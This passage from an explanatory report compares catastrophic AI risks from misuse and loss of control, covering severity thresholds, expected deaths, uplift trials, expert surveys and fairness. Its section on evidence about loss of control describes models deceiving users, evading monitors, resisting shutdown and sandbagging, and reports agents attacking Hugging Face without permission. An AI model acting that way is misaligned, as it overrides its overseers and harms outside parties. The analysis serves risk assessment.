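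Officials keep using matrices partly because people can take them in at a glance. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested that advantage in two online experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, participants saw two hypothetical flood risks, either on one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph of text. The likelihood bands were those of the UK register. Across both experiments, matrices did not always work better than text. Participants understood them better when the labels rose geometrically (1, 5, 25, 125, 625), as the quantities do. The 2026 register still numbers its bands from 1 to 5. Even experts struggle with logarithmic scales. In a survey of ecologists cited in the paper, 56% correctly read graphs that used them, against 93% for graphs with ordinary scales.

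### How large a catastrophe has to be

Definitions of "catastrophic" differ too much for the word to provide a common standard. As Anterola and colleagues describe them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover risks that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's concerns extend to existential threats, which endanger humanity's survival or its long-term future. The death of everyone alive would involve 160 million times as many people as the laws' threshold of 50.

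Academic definitions vary just as much. Baum and Barrett report that Atkinson (1999) defined a global catastrophe as the death of at least a quarter of humanity. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) put the minimum somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $1 billion and $1 trillion in damage. Baum and Barrett consider such thresholds arbitrary.

| Definition of a catastrophe | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
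|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK register's top band | Yes, by cost | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Depends where in their range the line falls | Depends where in their range the line falls | Yes |
| Atkinson | No | No | Yes |

The probability of a catastrophe in the example portfolio is about 5% a year by the SB 53 definition and 0.1% by Atkinson's. Two developers with identical risks could therefore honestly publish different numbers, depending on which definition each used. Raman and colleagues found no common definition or scale for intolerable AI risks, and they chose to collect existing practice rather than propose a standard severity scale.

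### The break-even probability

Expected deaths avoid these cut-offs because they count each death in the same way at every size of event. They also make it possible to ask how small the probability of loss of control would have to be before it ranked below biological misuse. That break-even probability, $p^*$, is the expected deaths from biological misuse divided by the deaths from loss of control:

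$$p^* = \frac{0.002 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{4{,}000{,}000}$$

Loss of control ranks below biological misuse only if its yearly probability is under one in 4 million. This break-even point moves only to one in 8 million with the lowest estimate for biological misuse, or to one in 2 million with the highest. The lowest estimate for loss of control, one in 20,000, is 200 times the central break-even point of one in 4 million.

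The ranking therefore depends on the least certain number in the portfolio. Years of careful work on biological misuse would not change the order, but a very convincing argument that loss of control is almost impossible could. Even if an analyst is 99.9% sure that loss of control can't happen, a 0.1% chance that its yearly probability is 0.1% makes the overall yearly probability one in a million, which is still four times the break-even point.

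People who accept this ranking can defend it as the result of counting every death equally. Eight billion deaths are 8,000 times a million, so even at half the probability, the expected deaths are 4,000 times as high. Someone who wants to rank biological misuse first at the central estimates could cap severity, but the cap would have to be below 2 million deaths, so the death of everyone on Earth would count for no more than the loss of one large city.

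Some ethicists would give extinction even more weight, because it also prevents all future lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much larger than the difference between killing 99% and killing nobody. Baum and Barrett estimate that the Earth will remain habitable for around a billion years. If the population stayed at 8 billion and each person lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year, or roughly 10<sup>17</sup> over the whole period. If we count those lives and assume the biological attack has no lasting effects, the break-even probability falls to one in 50 trillion.

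Baum and Barrett accept that future lives count equally, but they object that Parfit assumed the surviving 1% would quickly rebuild. If survivors never recovered, they argue, the loss could be comparable to extinction. They say the same of disasters that kill only millions or thousands, if the damage lasts.

Counting future generations can bring the pathways closer together, because smaller disasters may also have permanent effects. Suppose a biological attack that kills a million people had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent loss as bad as extinction. The yearly probability of such a loss through biological misuse would be 0.2% × 0.001, or one in 500,000. Loss of control, at one in 1,000, would be 500 times as likely to cause it, whereas the gap in expected harm was a factor of 4,000 when only present deaths counted. So an advocate of counting future generations can't assume that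 doing so favours work on extinction alone. Whether it does depends on how often smaller disasters have permanent effects, which hardly anyone knows.

### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

Critics object that this way of counting can give the most weight to the most extreme scenario, however unlikely it is. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, even a minute chance that it is real makes handing over the wallet the better choice by expected value. A research team that asks for money by describing ever larger disasters would be using the same trick, even if it believed its own claims.

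Infinite stakes make the problem worse. Baum and Barrett point out that if there is any chance that humanity's future has infinite value, then any action that reduces the risk of losing it arguably has infinite expected value. A funder could no longer use expected value to choose between two such actions, because both would have the same infinite value.

One proposed remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000, which was roughly a man in his fifties' chance of dying within the next day, a risk such men ignore. Under this rule, loss of control in the example portfolio would count in full at its central estimate of one in 1,000 and not at all at its lowest estimate of one in 20,000.

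The objection to this rule is that its result depends on how the risk is described. At the lowest estimate, the chance of loss of control within a century is about 0.5%, far above Buffon's cut-off, but the chance in any one year is below it. Biological misuse has a yearly probability of 0.2%. If it is divided into 30 equally likely kinds of attack, each has a yearly chance of one in 15,000, so the rule would discard every kind and therefore the whole pathway.

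Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give a deeper reply in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), which shows that every theory has to accept one of three unwelcome conclusions. In their example, someone is offered a certain benefit, then the chance to swap it for a vastly larger one that is very slightly less likely, then another such swap, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but a person who accepts enough of them gives up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. Avoiding that result means refusing a swap at some point, and so passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

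A sceptic can accept that and still prefer a little excess caution to handing over the wallet in Pascal's mugging. Another objection is practical and doesn't depend on any theory of value. Nobody can tell a one in a million chance of loss of control from a one in 10 million chance, yet the ranking of the risks reverses depending on which is right. Supporters can answer that so small an estimate may as easily be too low as too high, and that ignoring the risk also relies on an estimate that it is negligible.

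Baum and Barrett compare saving one life for certain with a one in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the gamble saves 0.8 lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the certain option. If 10<sup>17</sup> future lives are included, it saves 10 million in expectation. But the one person saved might also affect the long-term future, so Baum and Barrett say the answer could depend on whose life is at stake, and they call the comparison an open question.

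None of this gives much reason to dismiss loss of control in the example portfolio. A one in 1,000 chance per year isn't tiny, and the UK register has a band for risks below 0.2%. Someone who thinks the true chance is one in many millions can fairly raise the objection, but they first have to show that the chance is that low.

### Ranking by deliberation

Every scale so far converts harms by a rule that someone fixed in advance. The alternative is to describe each risk on many dimensions and ask people to rank the risks as wholes. Florig, Morgan and colleagues developed a procedure for this in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (2001), a pair of papers. It has five steps:

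1. Analysts define the risks and sort them into categories.
2. They choose the attributes that matter. These include the expected number of deaths and the largest number in a single episode, but also how well scientists understand the risk and how far people can control their exposure.
3. They write a short summary sheet for each risk, using the same attributes and layout every time.
4. Participants rank the risks, first alone and then in groups. They rank them as wholes after reading the sheets, and they also say how much each attribute matters to them, from which the analysts calculate a second ranking. Participants can compare the two, discuss them with the group and revise their own order.
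5. The analysts report the rankings together with the reasons and disagreements behind them.

Participants can check the two rankings in the fourth step against each other. A participant who puts great weight on deaths but ranks the deadliest risk near the bottom needs to reconsider either the weights or the ranking.

The researchers tested the method with 218 risk managers, using 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school, such as school bus accidents and radon. Both individuals' and groups' rankings of whole risks were reasonably consistent with the rankings calculated from their attribute weights. Different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most, and participants reported high satisfaction with the process. Consistency and agreement were both lower for the set of risks the researchers called high-variance.

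Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis later adapted the method to ten homeland security hazards, from natural disasters to terrorist attacks. The attributes had to change with the subject. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a related risk assessment method, covers health, safety and security, the economy, the environment and governance. It also has attributes for frequency, predictability and precision, so readers can see more than the size of the harm.

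For the example portfolio, a summary sheet could show the cyberattack's deaths and its $20 billion side by side without converting one into the other. The sheet for loss of control could show the expected 8 million deaths a year next to the range of probabilities behind that figure. A participant who distrusted the figure could rank the pathway lower and explain why, and others could challenge the explanation.

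The school test is only modest evidence that the method would work for catastrophes. Agreement among participants doesn't show that they are right, and people who can picture a bus accident may have no reliable sense of the difference between a million deaths and 8 billion. The method also ranks risks without measuring how much they differ. A group might rank loss of control first and biological misuse second, but a funder couldn't tell whether the two differed by a factor of two or 4,000.

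## Comparing risks that can be measured with risks that cannot

In the example portfolio, the highest estimate for biological misuse, 0.4% a year, is four times the lowest. For loss of control, the highest estimate, 2%, is 400 times the lowest. These ranges are invented, but they reflect a real difference in the evidence. Researchers can run experiments on misuse and count past attacks, whereas nobody has observed a permanent loss of control.

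### What a laboratory trial can measure

The most direct evidence on misuse comes from trials of uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools already available. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest such public trial in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks for tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

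The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference easily explained by chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

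The trial doesn't rule out that AI adds to the danger. So few people finished the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects.

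The trial also tested forecasters. Before the results were known, subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected AI to more than double the share of participants who finished, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. Both forecasts were too high. One trial can't settle how far to trust such forecasters, but nobody can yet check forecasts of loss of control in this way.

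An analyst still has to turn a trial result into a yearly risk. Suppose, using an invented figure, that biological misuse would have a probability of 0.15% a year without AI, and that AI multiplies this probability by the same factor as it multiplied success on a typical task in the trial. The risk with AI is then 0.21% a year, with a range from 0.11% to 0.39%, nearly the same range as in the example portfolio. But this range covers only the statistical uncertainty in one trial, and leaves out uncertainty about the 0.15%, how many people would try, what skilled users could do and how much newer models help. A range may be narrow just because the analyst measured one part of the risk and assumed the rest.

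### Attack records and risk models

Cyberattacks leave far more records. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, based partly on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the whole world. Even so, the top of the estimate's 90% interval is ten times the bottom. The records also don't show how much of the damage AI caused, so Anterola and colleagues use their own illustrative assumptions for that part.

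A risk model tries to fill this gap by breaking an attack into parts that experts can estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
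3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as scores on a test of hacking skills.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values repeatedly from the experts' ranges, to get a distribution of yearly damage.

The same group applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Because this takes experts weeks or months, the researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts and make estimates for all nine scenarios. In seven of them, the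 results indicated that the AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected damage.

The experts' answers varied widely. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected AI to increase the risk much more than the simulated experts did, in places by over ten times as much. The human estimates were also so skewed that more than three quarters of the distribution lay below the mean. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

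If this is the best that risk models can do for cyberattacks, we shouldn't expect them to be precise for the other pathways. The models are still useful because they show where experts disagree, and because events can prove them wrong. As Murray and colleagues point out, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, the model needs correcting. They also concede that their method probably underestimates risks with fat tails, in which rare extreme events account for much of the harm. This is a serious limitation if the method is used to set a limit on catastrophic risk.

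Records are less informative about biological attacks, but a long period without a catastrophe does rule out high probabilities. No biological attack in the past 50 years has killed a million people. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been 6%, the chance of 50 years without one would have been less than 5%. It would have been 82% at a yearly chance of 0.4% and 95% at 0.1%, so the record is little help in choosing between these two rates, which are the ends of the range in the example portfolio. The record also comes mostly from a time before AI could help attackers. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold for biological risk with the same kind of model they used for cyberattacks, and concluded that the evidence was too limited.

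### Evidence about loss of control

To assess the risk of loss of control, developers rely partly on behavioural tests. They place a model in a simulated task and watch whether it deceives its users, evades monitoring or resists being shut down. Such a test can show that a model will misbehave in a particular situation. It is much harder to show that the model won't misbehave elsewhere, especially if it can detect that it is being tested.

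A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The participants in the biology trial had no obvious reason to hide what they could do, but a misaligned model might. Murray and colleagues point out that hidden abilities would lower the estimates in every risk model that uses the test results, and that this could matter more than any other source of uncertainty. So a reassuring test result is weaker evidence about loss of control than a similar result would be about what novices can do in a laboratory.

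Incidents are another kind of evidence. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes the early stages of loss of control more credible, because it happened outside a simulation and affected another company. It is much weaker evidence about the later stages, in which people permanently lose control and billions die.

An analyst can work out how much such an incident should change an estimate. Suppose loss of control requires four steps, and the analyst had given the first, an AI system attacking an outside organisation without permission, a 50% chance. If the incident makes that step certain, the overall probability only doubles, unless the incident also changes the analyst's view of the later steps. It might well do so if, for instance, investigators found that the agents had hidden their plans.

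The same four steps can produce a range as wide as the one in the example portfolio. If the highest plausible figure for each step is about 4.5 times the lowest, multiplying the four together gives an overall probability whose highest value is about 400 times its lowest. If the errors in the four steps are unrelated, some will probably cancel out, and 90% of the results will fall within a range whose top is about 17 times its bottom. But sandbagging could push all four estimates in the same direction, so the analyst can't count on the errors cancelling out.

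Engineers have used such chains to assess nuclear reactors since the 1970s. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the traditional methods assume engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption fits AI systems poorly, because they do many kinds of task in open-ended settings and people can't easily follow how they reach their decisions. Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios in words and offers few methods for assigning them probabilities.

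Murray and colleagues believe their method could be extended to loss of control, because loss of control also involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. An earlier paper on the approach, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), describes loss-of-control scenarios as "by definition unprecedented". A model of loss of control could still show which step experts disagree about most, but it couldn't replace their guesses about that step with measurements.

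### What experts estimate

The largest recent survey to compare AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the probability and severity of 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

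The experts on average estimated that "dangerous capabilities" would have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks. That is about 4.7% a year if the chance is the same every year. Under the same assumption about safeguards, the average estimate for competition between developers or states was 16.6%, and 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. Even with practical safeguards, the average for every risk stayed above 5%.

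These figures can't show how misuse compares with loss of control. The category of dangerous capabilities covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI systems and accidents. A separate category combines AI-enabled weapons with cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a biological weapon made with AI's help could fit in either category. They describe the numbers as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Losses of $100 billion also count as a catastrophe, so an expert who thinks AI could easily cause them may give a high probability without expecting many deaths.

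Older estimates of the danger from AI as a whole vary even more, partly because they are answers to different questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups still differed by a factor of eight after months of exchanging arguments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The paper also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%.

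The superforecasters have a better record on questions with known outcomes, but those questions mostly concern familiar subjects over a few years. The experts know more about AI, but many of them chose the field because they already thought it was important or dangerous. Neither group has a record of forecasting extinctions. A decision-maker who reports only one group's answer favors that group's judgment, so it is better to publish both and check whether the decision depends on which one is used.

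### How the summary changes the ranking

People who agree on the range still have to choose a number from it. The table compares biological misuse and loss of control by probability alone. The cyberattack ranks first in every row because its lowest estimate, 3%, is higher than the highest estimate for either of the other two.

| Summary (all figures invented) | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Which is higher |
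|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.1% | 0.005% | Biological misuse |
| Central estimate | 0.2% | 0.1% | Biological misuse |
| Mean, if each range is log-uniform | 0.22% | 0.33% | Loss of control |
| Upper bound | 0.4% | 2% | Loss of control |

Log-uniform means that every doubling within the range is equally likely. For loss of control, the true probability is then as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.02% as between 1% and 2%. For a range from $a$ to $b$, the mean is

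$$\frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}$$

For loss of control, this is (2 − 0.005) ÷ ln 400, or 0.33%. For biological misuse, it is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ ln 4, or 0.22%. The central estimates in the portfolio are the medians of these distributions, so each true value is equally likely to be above or below its estimate.

The mean probability for loss of control is more than three times the median because half of the mean comes from values above 1%, even though there is only about a 12% chance that the true probability is that high. If the two probabilities are independent, there is a 62% chance that biological misuse is more probable than loss of control. Someone can therefore believe that biological misuse is probably the more likely danger and still get a higher mean for loss of control.

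Loss of control has the most expected deaths in every row, as it did in the earlier rankings. The ranking by probability matters to anyone who treats all catastrophes as equally severe, as Baum and Barrett do in their cost-effectiveness formula. Using the mean instead of the central estimate also raises the expected deaths from loss of control from 8 million a year to about 27 million.

**The mean.** The case for the mean comes from probability theory. Suppose an analyst thinks that the yearly probability of an event is either 0.1% or 1.1%, and that the two are equally likely. The chance that the event happens this year is then halfway between them, 0.6%. In general, if $f(p)$ describes how likely each value of the probability $p$ is, the chance of the event is

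$$P(\text{event}) = \int p\,f(p)\,dp$$

which is the mean. A funder who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible on average should therefore use it. The weakness is that the mean depends heavily on the shape of the distribution at the top, where there is least evidence. If every value between 0.005% and 2% were equally likely, the mean for loss of control would be 1%, three times the log-uniform figure. If the top of the log-uniform range were below about 1.2%, biological misuse would have the higher mean.

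The median is useful for summarising a panel because one unusual answer hardly affects it. Suppose eight experts put the probability of loss of control at 0.1% and a ninth puts it at 10%. The mean is 1.2% and the median is 0.1%. The median is the better guide if the ninth expert misread the question, but it discards the most important answer if that expert noticed a danger the others missed. The organisers need to find out why the ninth expert disagreed before choosing between the mean and the median.

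A regulator may prefer to use the upper bound of a risk estimate when a mistake would be irreversible and the developer has to show that its system is safe. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to pay for better evidence. The upper bound is much less suited to dividing a budget, because it doesn't reflect how unlikely the highest value is. It also depends on how wide a range the analyst chooses. Given the same evidence, one analyst might choose a bound with a 1 in 20 chance of being exceeded and another a bound with a 1 in 1,000 chance, so comparing two pathways is meaningless unless both bounds are set by the same rule.

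### Assessments that avoided a single ranking

Some assessors have decided not to compare such risks by probability. The research organisation RAND assessed artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report that the US Congress required. The report gives two reasons for not focusing on probabilities.

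The first reason was a lack of evidence. Some of the dangers were entirely new, some had happened only in the distant past, and others arose from processes that scientists poorly understood. Willis and colleagues thought structured expert surveys would probably also be inadequate for very new risks. The second reason was that the risks arise in very different ways, so ranking them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

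Their own findings show the problem. Geological records suggest that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%, even though the direct effects of the weapons are well understood. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. They also found little evidence for judging the risk from a deliberately engineered disease, so the risk of biological misuse isn't well measured either.

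Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each danger instead of ranking the dangers by probability. They asked how each could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, whether the risk was changing, what could reduce it and how good the evidence was. The consequences included deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdowns in society and loss of human capabilities. This approach lets planners act on the parts of a danger that are well understood. For example, they can prepare for the sulphur that a supervolcano would put into the atmosphere without knowing in which century it will erupt.

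In its 2010 *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*, the US National Research Council concluded that no single meaningful indicator could combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters. It advised the department against attempting a fully quantitative assessment across all the hazards it handled. Natural hazards have long records, but terrorists choose their targets and adapt to defences, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. The council still saw value in comparing the risks qualitatively.

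By that reasoning, a safeguard's past success rate could go out of date for both misuse and loss of control. A person trying to misuse a model can look for a way around a new filter, and a misaligned model might look for a way around a new monitor. Cyberattackers adapt too, but they attack so often that defenders can keep collecting new data.

The objection to both assessments is that a developer with $10 million for safety still has to divide it among the pathways. If the official assessment doesn't compare them, the developer will do so privately, and nobody will be able to check the reasoning. That is a good argument for writing down rough probabilities as well as RAND's descriptions, but it doesn't justify merging them into one score. Readers couldn't tell whether a pathway scored high because there was strong evidence of danger or because hardly anything was known about it.

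### Neglecting a risk and inflating it

Willis and colleagues argue that deeply uncertain risks belong in an assessment. They compare a decision-maker who acts only on measured risks to a man who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. They also stress that low confidence in an estimate is different from low probability. Low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the estimate, perhaps upwards.

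This mistake often happens without anyone arguing for it. A team that works on misuse can report that a new filter cut successful attempts by half, while a team that studies misaligned models may have nothing comparable to show after a year. A manager who rewards measurable results will gradually move money to the first team. In the example portfolio, the manager would then be neglecting the source of nearly all the expected deaths, even though the estimate's only flaw is that it is uncertain.

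The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as evidence of danger. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a failure that was recent and well publicised, or of a theoretical risk that people discuss a great deal. The Hugging Face attack is recent and well known, so forecasts made soon after it may need particular care.

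Averaging can also inflate a risk. Suppose an analyst becomes less sure about the probability of loss of control and widens its range to between 0.001% and 10%, keeping the median at 0.1%. The log-uniform mean rises from 0.33% to 1.1%, so expected deaths more than triple even though nobody has found a new way for AI systems to escape control.

A defender of the mean would say this is correct, because if the probability really could be as high as 10%, the danger is greater than the analyst thought. A sceptic would ask why the analyst kept the median fixed, since greater ignorance could equally be a reason to keep the mean at 0.33% and lower the median. The two disagree about whether the 10% is a real possibility or only a number that nobody has ruled out, so the analyst should explain how the probability could be that high. If the explanation requires current models to be hiding dangerous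 abilities, for example, others can look for signs of that.

The same standard has to apply to misuse. The range for biological misuse could be too narrow, since a very similar range came from the statistics of one trial with old models and an invented starting figure. If an analyst widens the range to 0.02% to 2% to allow for newer models, skilled attackers and doubt about the number of attempts, the median stays at 0.2% but the mean rises to 0.43%, again higher than the 0.33% for loss of control. The two ranges now have the same upper bound. Loss of control had the higher mean only because the analyst had allowed for the unknowns in that pathway and not for those in misuse.

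Murray and colleagues recommend prioritizing the experiments that could change the estimated risk most. For ranking the risks by probability, that means testing whether estimates above 1% for loss of control are credible, and running larger uplift trials with current models and more skilled participants. Repeating the 2025 trial with the same models and more novices would make the range for biological misuse look more precise, but it wouldn't address the main reasons to doubt that range.

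## Weighing who bears the risk and who imposes it

An accurate count of expected deaths would still leave out who bears a risk, who gains from it and who agreed to it. Suppose three dangers each threaten a group of 1,000 people, and each has an expected toll of one death:

| Danger | Each person's risk | Chance that nobody dies | Worst realistic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks: each person separately has a 0.1% chance of dying | 0.1% | 37% | A handful of deaths |
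| Shared disaster: there is a 0.1% chance that everyone dies together | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 deaths |
| Named victim: one known person will die | 100% for one person, zero for the rest | Zero | One death |

Many people would object most to the case with a named victim, who carries the whole burden for the other 999. Others would object most to the shared disaster, because it could wipe out a community. Expected deaths can't reflect either objection, since they are the same in every row.

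The usual argument for comparing options by expected deaths is that choosing the option with the fewest saves the most lives over many decisions. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) accepts this for routine dangers such as road accidents. If 300 people a year are expected to die on a region's roads with compulsory seat belts and 400 without them, the law will save about 100 lives a year, because chance evens out over so many accidents.

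Outcomes don't average out in the same way for rare events. Hansson compares a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 50 people with a 10% chance of one that kills one person. The larger accident has half the expected deaths, but nobody can know in advance which choice will lead to fewer actual deaths. A regulator can restore some of the averaging by applying one rule to many such decisions. Hansson argues that this stops working for an event like nuclear war, because good results elsewhere could never balance it out. The same is true of loss of control in the example portfolio.

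### Why equal risk and avoiding catastrophe conflict

A utility function, a formula that gives each number of deaths a value, can favour an equal spread of risk or count large disasters as especially bad, but it can't do both. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). A case with two people shows why. Let $u(x)$ be the value of an outcome with $x$ deaths, where higher is better.

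1. Start with an unequal risk. One person is certain to die and the other is safe, so the value is $u(1)$.
2. Make the risks equal without changing the expected deaths. Each person now has an independent 50% chance of dying, so there is a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two.
3. Someone who prefers equal risks must prefer this new arrangement:

$$\tfrac14 u(0) + \tfrac12 u(1) + \tfrac14 u(2) > u(1)$$

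4. Subtracting $\tfrac12 u(1)$ from both sides and doubling the result gives

$$\tfrac12 u(0) + \tfrac12 u(2) > u(1)$$

The last line means that this person would rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one certain death. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has the opposite preference. The steps also work if any number of other people are certain to die, so the conflict also arises when the death toll is large.

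For the group of 1,000, a formula that always favours equal risk ranks the shared disaster as the best of the three dangers and the named victim as the worst, while one that always penalises larger disasters does the reverse. Both rank the independent risks second, though many people would probably rank them first. A formula could rank them first by favouring equal risk when few people might die and avoiding catastrophe when many might, but it would then no longer favour equal risk where the most lives are at stake.

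Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested whether people are averse to catastrophe or prefer equal risk. They asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population and independent risks that add up to one expected death. Most people showed an aversion to catastrophe, at least for this kind of choice.

The victim in their version is unidentified, which suggests a way to resolve the conflict. If a lottery chooses who dies, each of the 1,000 people has a 0.1% risk and exactly one dies, so risk is equal and a catastrophe is impossible. Keeney's formula can't score the lottery higher for equalizing risk, because the score depends only on the number of deaths, and one person dies whether a lottery or a manager picks the victim. The conflict comes partly from trying to infer fairness from the number of deaths.

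Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished ex ante equity, which concerns the process that exposes people to risk, from ex post equity, which concerns who eventually dies. A fair lottery that kills one of 1,000 people is equal ex ante but unequal ex post. Loss of control that kills everyone is equal in both senses, so equality alone is no reason to accept a risk.

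Past exposure may matter too. *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* calls ex ante equity the more controversial of the two and proposes defining it to account for historical inequity. For example, residents who have lived beside a chemical plant for decades may have a fair complaint if a lottery also assigns their town the next dangerous laboratory.

### Who gains, who agreed and who is exposed

So far, everyone in the group has had the same stake in the activity that creates the risk. That is often untrue of large projects such as power plants, where, as Keeney observed in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), a small group may bear the risk while a different group receives the benefits. With AI, the gains are concentrated and the exposure can be worldwide:

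| Group | What they gain | What they agreed to | Exposure to biological misuse | Exposure to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's owners and staff | Profits, shares and salaries | They chose to take part | Much like their neighbours' | Everyone's |
| Users | The services they use | Terms of service, which don't amount to accepting a catastrophe | Much like their neighbours' | Everyone's |
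| Other people in the same country | Indirect gains, such as better medicine | At most, what their elected government allows | Depends on where an attack happens | Everyone's |
| People in other countries | Indirect gains, often smaller | Nothing, and they can't vote for the developer's regulator | Can be worse where hospitals are weak | Everyone's |
| Future people | Whatever progress survives | Nothing, because they can't be asked | They inherit any lasting damage | They may never be born |

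Even people alive now differ widely in how much they have consented to these risks. Investors could read the warning about weapons and uncontrolled agents in Anthropic's stock market filing and decline to buy the shares. A farmer in a country without an AI developer has had no such choice. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in a test when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, yet it bore part of the harm from a test that OpenAI stood to learn from.

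Misuse and loss of control also differ in who imposes the risk. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon means to kill people and carries most of the blame, though the developer contributes to the danger by supplying the tool. With loss of control, nobody has to intend the harm, so responsibility falls mainly on those who built, released or permitted the system. A developer can argue that its own systems add little marginal risk because rivals would create the same danger anyway, but this doesn't show that anyone consented to the risk.

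If loss of control killed everyone, developers would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful that they mostly lack with a distant biological attack. But sharing the danger doesn't give them permission to take the risk. An owner who expects to make a billion dollars might accept a 0.1% chance of dying, while a neighbour would face the same chance without the billion. Hansson argues that it matters morally whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to get rich.

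A danger's geographical reach doesn't show who in that area suffers most. Willis and colleagues note that vulnerable communities tend to have fewer resources to prevent harm or recover from it, and that the people who set priorities often neglect them. They also describe the view that a government has special responsibilities to its own community, and the objection that this view is too parochial. Such responsibilities could justify spending more to protect citizens than to protect foreigners, but they are a much weaker justification for exposing foreigners to a new danger so that citizens can profit.

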